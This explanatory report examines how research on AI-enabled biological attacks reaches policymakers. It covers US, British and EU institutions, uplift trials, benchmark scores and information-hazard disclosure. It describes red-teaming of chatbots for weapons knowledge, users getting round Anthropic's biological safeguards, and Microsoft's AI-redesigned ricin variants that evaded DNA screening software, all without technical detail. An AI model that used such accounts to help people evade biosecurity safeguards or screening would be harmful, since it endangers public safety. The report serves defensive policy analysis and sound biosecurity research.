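# How research on AI-enabled biological attacks reaches policymakers

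## The findings, the decision-makers and the path between them

An AI-enabled biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm, with help from an AI system in planning, design or laboratory work. The term excludes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Specialists call protection against deliberate misuse biosecurity and protection against accidents biosafety, though many government policies deal with both.

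For several years, researchers at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government institutes have tested whether AI systems could help someone carry out a biological attack. Governments decide who may hold dangerous pathogens, what checks sellers of synthetic DNA must make, which experiments receive public funding and what obligations AI developers have to the public. Researchers seldom hold any of those powers, so a finding changes policy only if someone with those powers receives it, understands it and uses it.

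### Chatbots and biological design tools

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models trained largely on text. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Biological design tools are trained on biological data instead, and predict or generate proteins, genomes or other molecules. In 2025, the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced one such tool, Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate long stretches of new sequence.

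*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the danger of chatbots from that of future design tools. Chatbots could give novices guidance that once required an expert. Future design tools could help someone produce pathogens that are entirely new or more harmful than known ones.

The difference also affects which remedies are open to an official. A fairly small number of companies make frontier models, and a company that runs its own chatbot can train it to refuse requests and can close suspicious accounts. Design tools come from many developers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysts behind that count examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those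 they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Chan and colleagues add that the training methods developers use to restrict chatbots transfer poorly to biological models. The distinction is less clear now that chatbots can operate specialised tools for users. Still, an official who hears only that "AI" can design a virus does not know whether to contact a company such as OpenAI or a university laboratory.

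### What counts as a finding

Evidence reaches government in several forms, which answer different questions.

- In red-teaming, experts play an adversary to find out what harmful help a system would give. The result is a specialist judgement, often with details that the experts cannot publish.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on which researchers compare models with one another and with people. The Virology Capabilities Test poses laboratory-troubleshooting problems, and virologists answering within their own specialities supply the human score.
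- A trial of uplift measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. In one randomised trial, 153 people attempted laboratory tasks.
- Sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice known as nucleic acid synthesis screening. Researchers test whether dangerous orders would get through. A Microsoft team did this with digital designs of toxins and then patched the gaps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).
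- In a demonstration of biological design, scientists use an AI tool to design something and then find out in the laboratory whether it works. The journal *Science* published one in August 2026, in which the products were viruses that infect bacteria, not people.
- Developers sometimes report misuse they have seen. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described users who had got round its biological safeguards, and noted that they were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm.

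Developers publish many of their own test results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. They often compare the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which the company requires itself to apply stronger safeguards.

### Who decides in the United States

Congress writes laws and budgets, but it has passed little law on this subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. Congress has not enacted broad regulatory powers over AI either. Members have introduced bills, including one that would require the next federal biodefense threat assessment to cover engineered biology. Staff in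 members' offices and on committees do most of the technical reading for such bills, meet the researchers and draft the text, so they are the main audience in Congress for most findings.

In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and draws up research rules that apply across agencies. These rules usually work through conditions on funding. For example, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), anyone taking federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA from providers that met the framework's terms. The National Security Council coordinates the defence, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies. It had a health security unit, which the second Trump administration closed.

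A newer body, the "Super Intelligence Force", may matter more in the short run. President Trump set it up on 4 October 2026 under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting, the group asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine biosecurity among other risks, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet RedState. A request like that gives researchers a named recipient and a deadline, which they seldom have.

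The departments divide the remaining work.

- Health and Human Services leads the response to pandemics. Its National Institutes of Health (NIH) attaches biosafety conditions to research funding, and it compiles the select agent list together with the Agriculture Department, which protects crops and livestock.
- Commerce houses three relevant bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports.
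- Homeland Security assesses and prepares for threats inside the country, and the Defense Department handles biological weapons.
- The Energy Department runs national laboratories, whose scientists can work with classified material.
- The FBI, part of the Justice Department, investigates suspected plots. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 also makes it one of the authorities that will receive reports of flagged DNA orders, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

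States can legislate where Congress has not. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help people with biological weapons. Otherwise, the company that built a model makes many of the decisions about its safeguards.

### Why no agency owns the problem

No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy spread its goals across fifteen agencies with overlapping authorities, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks.

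The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* describes a "streetlight effect", in which each agency recognises only the concerns that its existing tools can address. NIH's guidelines bind institutions that take federal money, so privately funded research falls outside them. Export-control officials recognise what they can stop at a border. A finding that no agency has the tools to address can interest all of them without any of them being responsible for it.

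If researchers showed that a freely available design tool could generate a dangerous sequence, neither of the two relevant policies the White House issued in 2026 would give officials an obvious way to control the tool itself. The July policy on high-risk research, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part, such as a country the government regards as a threat. The November screening policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the people who build design tools. Both policies might apply later, when someone orders the DNA or plans the experiment.

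The Federation of American Scientists wants a consolidated body. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan commission with four sitting members of Congress, also wanted one in 2025. The federation claims that a single agency would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. Nobody can check that claim, and a merger might only move the disputes between health, trade and security officials inside one agency. The burden that the present arrangement places on anyone bringing a finding to the government is easier to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

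### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, evaluates frontier models. Its findings therefore originate within government, but it is not a regulator, and ministers decide what to do with the findings. The 2023 Biological Security Strategy sets the wider framework for how Britain detects, prevents and responds to biological risks.

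In Brussels, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from developers and run its own evaluations of their models. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists help with biological weapons among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. It is therefore clearer in Brussels than in Washington who should receive a finding about a chatbot, but not one about a small academic design tool, which may fall outside the Act's duties.

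One country's policy decisions can also affect other countries. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) notes parallel screening initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American market-access requirements may spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty.

### How an issue gets attention

The American political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some issues and neglect others. He described three largely independent streams that run through government. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as needing action, perhaps after an accident or a study. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and argue over cost and feasibility, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections,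 public mood, changes of administration and the strength of organised interests.

Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a policy window, and he called the people who use it to join the three streams policy entrepreneurs.

Most findings about AI and biology belong to the problem stream. A finding can be correct and alarming and still not change policy, because there may be no workable proposal to attach to it or no politician willing to spend effort on it. DNA screening has fared better. Hopkins traces its momentum to biosecurity-related incidents, industry support for codified requirements and national-security concern in both parties, which correspond fairly well to Kingdon's problems, proposals and politics. But she lists congressional gridlock among the remaining obstacles.

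Political willingness to address biological risks can change for reasons that have little to do with biology. The second Trump administration began by removing barriers to AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its approach began to shift in spring 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks, and signs of greater official interest in biological dangers followed. The discovery that models could hack networks seems to have helped biosecurity researchers get officials' attention.

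Kingdon's model has limits as a guide. He built it to explain how issues get onto the agenda, not what officials then decide or carry out. Policy windows are also much easier to identify once they have closed.

### Received, understood, cited, acted on

People who say that a finding "had impact" can mean very different things. In 1980 the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed a seven-step scale that runs from the reception of research to its impact. For findings on AI and biology, four distinctions matter most.

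An official has *received* a finding when it reaches them, in a briefing or as an unread attachment. They have *understood* it when they could explain what the researchers did and did not measure. An official who hears that a model outscored virologists on a test, and concludes that it can guide a beginner through an experiment, has received the finding but misunderstood it. The finding is *cited* when it appears in a bill, a speech, a hearing or a policy document. Government has *acted on* the finding when the finding changes a decision, which may be a rule, a budget line, a new test or a deliberate choice to leave things as they are.

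These do not always come in order. *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* summarises seven patterns of use that Carol Weiss, a founder of the study of how governments use research, described in 1979. In what she called tactical use, decision-makers refer to research to delay a decision or deflect criticism, so a finding can be cited many times without affecting policy. In "enlightenment", no single study changes a policy, but ideas from a body of work gradually change how officials think, which can give even an uncited finding a large effect.

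In *Knowledge in process?*, de Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010) reviewed six explanations of how research comes to be used in policy. The simplest, "knowledge push", assumes that good research will be used because it is good. They judged quality necessary but not sufficient, and preferred an explanation in which use grows out of sustained contact between researchers and policymakers. They studied epidemiology in Dutch municipalities, where the law requires local health policy to be based on research. American officials have no such general duty to base policy on studies of chatbots and pathogens, so contact may matter more there, though the Dutch work cannot show that.

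### Why cause is hard to prove

The November 2026 screening policy shows how hard it is to trace a policy to its causes. It followed an earlier framework, a presidential order to replace that framework, an open letter to Congress calling for mandatory screening, Microsoft's results and the general alarm over AI-driven hacking. Any of these may have influenced the policy, but the order of events alone can't show which ones did, because we can't observe what would have happened if one of them had been missing.

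There is also little record of the exchanges that matter most. Briefings on dangerous capabilities take place in private, and the public knows of OpenAI's recent round of meetings through one unnamed person familiar with them. Officials may have forgotten where an idea came from, and researchers, companies and funders have reason to claim credit.

Some cases offer better evidence of influence. A policy may repeat a study's distinctive wording or adopt its specific recommendation. An official may testify that a briefing changed their mind, or a clause may appear in drafts soon after a briefing. This can make it likely that the research influenced the decision. Without such evidence, one can safely say only that a finding preceded a decision, or that officials cited it.

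### The stages a finding passes through

*Pathways to “Evidence-Informed” Policy and Practice* warns that models built from stages can make policymaking look more logical and linear than it is, and that evidence rarely remains intact on the way. The steps described here are therefore a simplification. Researchers first have to settle what their evidence supports. They then decide what to disclose, because true information can create danger, which specialists call an information hazard. One option is tiered access, which gives the public a general account and only vetted readers the sensitive detail. The finding next needs a channel, such as a private briefing, a congressional hearing, an open letter or a company's own report. It also needs someone in or near government with the expertise to interpret it. It must be framed to connect with a decision that person's office can make, and it must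 arrive while that decision is still open.

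## What the evidence allows a researcher to say

An official usually wants to know whether AI makes a biological attack more likely. No experiment can measure that directly, since it would need people who intend harm, dangerous pathogens and a great deal of time. Researchers instead measure something simpler and infer the rest. For example, they might score a chatbot's answers or see how far a novice gets in a laboratory with harmless materials. How much they can claim depends on how closely the task resembles an attack, what they compared the AI system with, and when they did the study, because each result applies to the models of its time.

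### The first tests, in 2023

The earliest results to reach senior officials are about models that developers have long since replaced. People still quote these results, which also show how red-teaming differs from measuring uplift.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, began testing chatbots in February 2023. That December, its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, described the work in a *Written Statement* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI risk. He named Anthropic as the developer that first approached Gryphon but did not name any model versions.

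Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge someone would need at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the next generation would make fewer errors.

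With evidence like this, a researcher can say that a model has accurate and relevant knowledge and will give it out. They can't say that the model provides uplift, because nobody in the test worked without the model. Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming alone did not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well. Answers that are right only some of the time add another difficulty, because Gryphon's specialists could recognise the accurate ones but a novice might not.

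The think tank RAND, working with Gryphon, made the missing comparison in an experiment. Teams of similar experience and training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Casagrande told the forum that the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. He also suggested that the models made too many errors to support a long scientific plan, or that the participants did not yet know how to use them well.

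In January 2024, RAND published Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Its abstract presents "final results" and concludes that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to a secondhand summary by the training company AI CERTs, judges scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale, and plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone. Plans made with one of the two models, which the summary calls only A and B, scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

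The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. A study with few teams could easily miss a real effect, so this result does not show that the models had none.

Casagrande and RAND were almost certainly describing the same project. In both accounts, RAND leads the work and compares attack plans made with and without a model. The dates also fit, since Mouton and colleagues had published preliminary findings in October 2023 and left the operational effect to future research. It is less certain that both accounts used the same data. Casagrande gave no scores, so nobody can check his operational result against the final figures, and he may have seen results from only some of the teams.

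The measure may also have changed. Casagrande treated operations and science separately, whereas the viability score, as AI CERTs describes it, covered both, so an advantage in one part of a plan could disappear in the total. Either explanation would account for the shift, but both are inferences. A researcher who cites this work should use the final report and should not present the December statement as a separate study that found the opposite.

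### What a test score means

SecureBio, a Massachusetts nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 troubleshooting questions, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 news feature in Hindustan Times. About three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%. The latest models at the time of the feature scored between 55% and 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities, which is probably the result officials have heard most often.

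An average of 22% seems very low for leading experts, but the scoring explains part of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer has to identify all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often virologists succeed at work, where they can take longer and ask for help.

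Two scores reported for the same test may not be comparable either. The developers of the Beam model excluded every question that needed an image, which left 107 of the 279 they counted in the full set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against reading the result as a score on the whole test. It also reports that Beam scored 61% on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, where a score of 31% is above the expert median.

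A researcher can say from these scores that a model answers practical virology questions better than most specialists working alone. That is a reasonable basis for asking a developer to test further or strengthen its safeguards. It doesn't show that a beginner could ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the advice by hand.

Low test scores were more useful to officials than high ones. Luca Righetti, a biosecurity researcher writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), points out that companies could once help to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer offer that reassurance. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

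Newer benchmarks are closer to laboratory work but do not include it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan the assembly of DNA, using a simulator to check the plans. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about laboratory procedures, models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task required unwritten know-how or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer.

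### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested people as well as models. They gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet, which let the researchers compare each person's results with and without chatbots. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, usually did one long computing task each, with or without chatbots. The chatbots included o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic.

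Zhang and colleagues found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with chatbots beat the experts, who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with chatbots scored 28% and the experts 22%.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports the same result as a rise in accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. These rounded figures give a ratio nearer 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division. An official who hears only "four times" may think the chatbots made novices competent, but participants who had them still got about five in six answers wrong. Someone who hears only "17%" may not realise that experts also score poorly on some of these tests. A researcher should give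 both percentages along with the ratio.

The comparison with the internet makes this stronger evidence of uplift than any benchmark score. But the participants knew whether they had chatbots, which may have affected their effort, and some had experience evaluating language models, so they were not typical beginners. The group without science backgrounds was also very small.

The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues infer that people were not getting the best out of the models. If so, uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stayed the same. The study supports the claim that mid-2025 chatbots helped novices solve biology problems on a computer. It does not show whether that help would carry over to a laboratory, which a trial in the summer of 2025 tested.

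### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

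The chatbot group could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so the trial tested what the models could do, not how well their safeguards worked.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with chatbots completed all three, as did five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives rounded rates for the separate tasks, which varied much more.

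| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the chatbot group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 80% against 63%. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and the more results a team tests, the more likely one is to look significant by chance.

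The chatbot group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the other group completed the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people progress.

Because so few people finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. A figure below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely, so the data are compatible with a slight decrease in success, no effect or a considerable increase. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval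 of 0.69 to 2.35.

The team did this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance. A researcher can fairly tell an official that the best estimate was a modest benefit on individual tasks, and that the trial could not rule out no benefit. It would be wrong to say that AI makes novices 1.4 times better at building viruses.

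### How large an effect the trial could detect

A finding of "no significant difference" is reassuring only if the trial would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter if there was one. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The actual groups were about that size, but only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, which greatly reduced the study's power to detect a difference between the groups.

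A standard approximation gives the size of effect that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates in the two groups and *n* is the number of people in each, the difference has to satisfy:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ ≈ (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

The 1.645 comes from the trial's one-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.842 from its 80% power. Putting in 6.6% for *p*₁ and 76 for *n* gives a *p*₂ of about 20%. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, because the simple approximation is unreliable when successes are so rare. Allowing for the stricter test raises *p*₂ to roughly 22%. About 17 of the 77 chatbot users would have had to finish, compared with five of the 76 others.

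The published power figures are a little more favourable but lead to a similar conclusion. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the internet group's observed success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%). So if chatbots had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

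The result is still informative because subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted in a companion survey that 27% of the chatbot group would finish, and about 5% did. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, reports that it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A researcher can fairly tell an official that the trial found no sign of the large effect many experts expected, but saying it proved that chatbots don't help would go too far.

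### Why the chatbot users failed

Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot teach. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested that interpretation against the participants' notebooks and chatbot transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choices a person can make entirely at a computer.

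Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 requested materials, and the trial team originally recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at that stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 16% for the task as a whole.

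The chatbots had often given wrong advice, so at least some of the failures were due to the models rather than participants' poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

The 41% should be interpreted with care because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, and nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound plan. SecureBio has also argued publicly that people overrate practical skill as a barrier, although the detailed counts make this analysis easier to check than most arguments on the subject. The analysis supports the claim that bad advice was an important cause of failure in 2025, and it shows that newer models give better advice on those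 points. Only another trial can establish whether novices with newer models succeed more often.

### The dispute over real uplift

Sceptics have a serious case, much of it about tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Scientists have to work out why a delicate experiment failed, and textbooks alone don't teach that.

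Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The trial offers some support for this. Joe Torres, a co-author, described chatbots that quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Participants who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

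Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and divided the process into separate and partly simplified tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, carry out the whole process, and produce enough of the agent to cause harm. No public study has tested whether AI helps with producing that amount. The trial therefore cannot show that a novice who completed the core tasks could carry out an attack.

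Sceptics also object that many alarming claims are made without a comparison with using the internet alone. Gryphon's red-teaming and the benchmark scores lack this comparison, but the RAND experiment, Zhang and colleagues' study and the laboratory trial all had internet-only groups.

Benchmark scores did not predict success in the laboratory. Trial participants with access to o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on a benchmark, completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. This is perhaps the most damaging evidence against inferring practical danger from a test score, and anyone who makes that inference has to explain the result.

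Those who are more worried reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that people can readily learn these, they cite the 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. However, those students usually have teachers and equipment, and outsiders can't easily check the claim about the simplest route because the details would themselves be dangerous.

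The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus. Righetti also thinks it important that any novices completed the core tasks. Five of the nine who did had no chatbot, so this is evidence about how much people can learn from the internet, not about uplift.

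The trial may also have underestimated what chatbots can do. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. METR adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. On the other hand, participants had free supplies and chatbots without safety filters, which made their work easier than an attacker's would be. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

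Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, suggests that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely than novices to benefit from AI. The public evidence on this is thin and mixed. According to the Hindustan Times feature, Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level experts work much faster and write better procedures than experts who used only the internet. However, all of those procedures contained a critical error that would have made them fail.

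On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right about novices using the 2025 models. Nobody has shown that chatbots let beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The sceptics' case is weaker as a prediction, because it relies partly on mistakes that newer models no longer make. A researcher can defend both statements to an official, and should give the date of the models along with the result.

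Officials can still make decisions despite the uncertainty, and Righetti's recommendations make sense whether the next trial finds a large effect or none. He recommends large trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still mislead. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which a government institute or a group of companies could afford, though he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

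Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial before the end of 2026. Its results could reduce the uncertainty about novices and newer models, but public experiments still won't be able to answer some questions. Making parts of a real weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so researchers will have to keep inferring the most serious risks from experiments with harmless substitutes.

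## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

Researchers who know what their evidence supports still have to decide how much of it to disclose. Detail makes a finding more persuasive and lets other people check it, but it may also help someone plan an attack or suggest the idea to someone who had not considered it.

Tessa Alexanian, who works at the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), co-wrote Microsoft's study of AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening. In a Microsoft podcast, she recalled discussing the study in January 2025 with people who had signed a set of commitments on responsible biological design. They found it much more convincing than other papers they had read about AI and biosecurity because it had data. Those papers contained little data, often, she thought, because the writers feared misuse.

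### What makes information hazardous

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this standard definition in 2011, and *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), adopts it. False claims can also do harm, but people can correct them without losing anything of value. Withholding a true finding may deprive defenders of information they need.

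Bostrom divided information hazards into many kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. Cutting the methods from a paper reduces the data hazard but does little about the other two.

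Almost any biological fact could conceivably help someone do harm, so the broad definition is not enough to decide what to withhold. Atanda and colleagues focus on information that someone could misuse with little or no modification and that poses a significant threat, for example to public health, agriculture or national security.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues urged scientists to anticipate hazards before starting work, to consider how much the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and to disclose it in the way that most favours the well-meaning. For example, reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it helps defenders a great deal and attackers hardly at all, whereas a press release about the flaw reaches both at once.

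What is already available also matters. Alexanian said that for each item, her team asked whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what anyone could already find or build. They were able to publish more as a result.

When several research groups each decide alone whether to publish a dangerous finding, the risk that at least one publishes it by mistake can rise with the number of groups. Suppose five groups make the same discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. In practice, groups with similar training may make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. Even so, a group that thinks a finding is safe has good reason to ask whether others have withheld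 it, and why.

### Whether warnings attract attackers

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract attackers comes from al-Qaeda. In 2001, the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that the group's leaders had used. He published some of its contents in The Atlantic in 2004, including a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that people could make them easily from available materials.

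This is direct evidence that public warnings can interest a terrorist group in these weapons, but it is one man's account of his own group's motives. Al-Qaeda was already looking for ways to kill large numbers of people and might have pursued these weapons anyway. Zawahiri also wrote that the fastest way to start would be to find a specialist, so the warnings had given him the idea but not the ability to carry it out. According to Atanda and colleagues, he later studied Western scientific publications and the group set up a rudimentary laboratory, but its planned anthrax attack never happened.

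According to Zawahiri, the warnings stressed how easy the weapons were to make. Researchers can often leave out how easy something is. An official deciding whether to require better DNA screening needs to know that the checks failed and how to improve them, but does not need a public statement that anyone could exploit the failure.

Staying silent about the whole subject would achieve less now than it might have in the 1990s. Alexanian recalled that engineered pandemics came first in a list of AI dangers discussed around the UN General Assembly in 2025. Another general warning adds little to what is already public, but one about a specific, unfixed weakness could add much more.

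### Microsoft's disclosure, step by step

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin, then tested whether the software that DNA sellers use would detect them. It missed nearly all of them. They worked entirely on computers, so nobody knew how many of the designs would be toxic.

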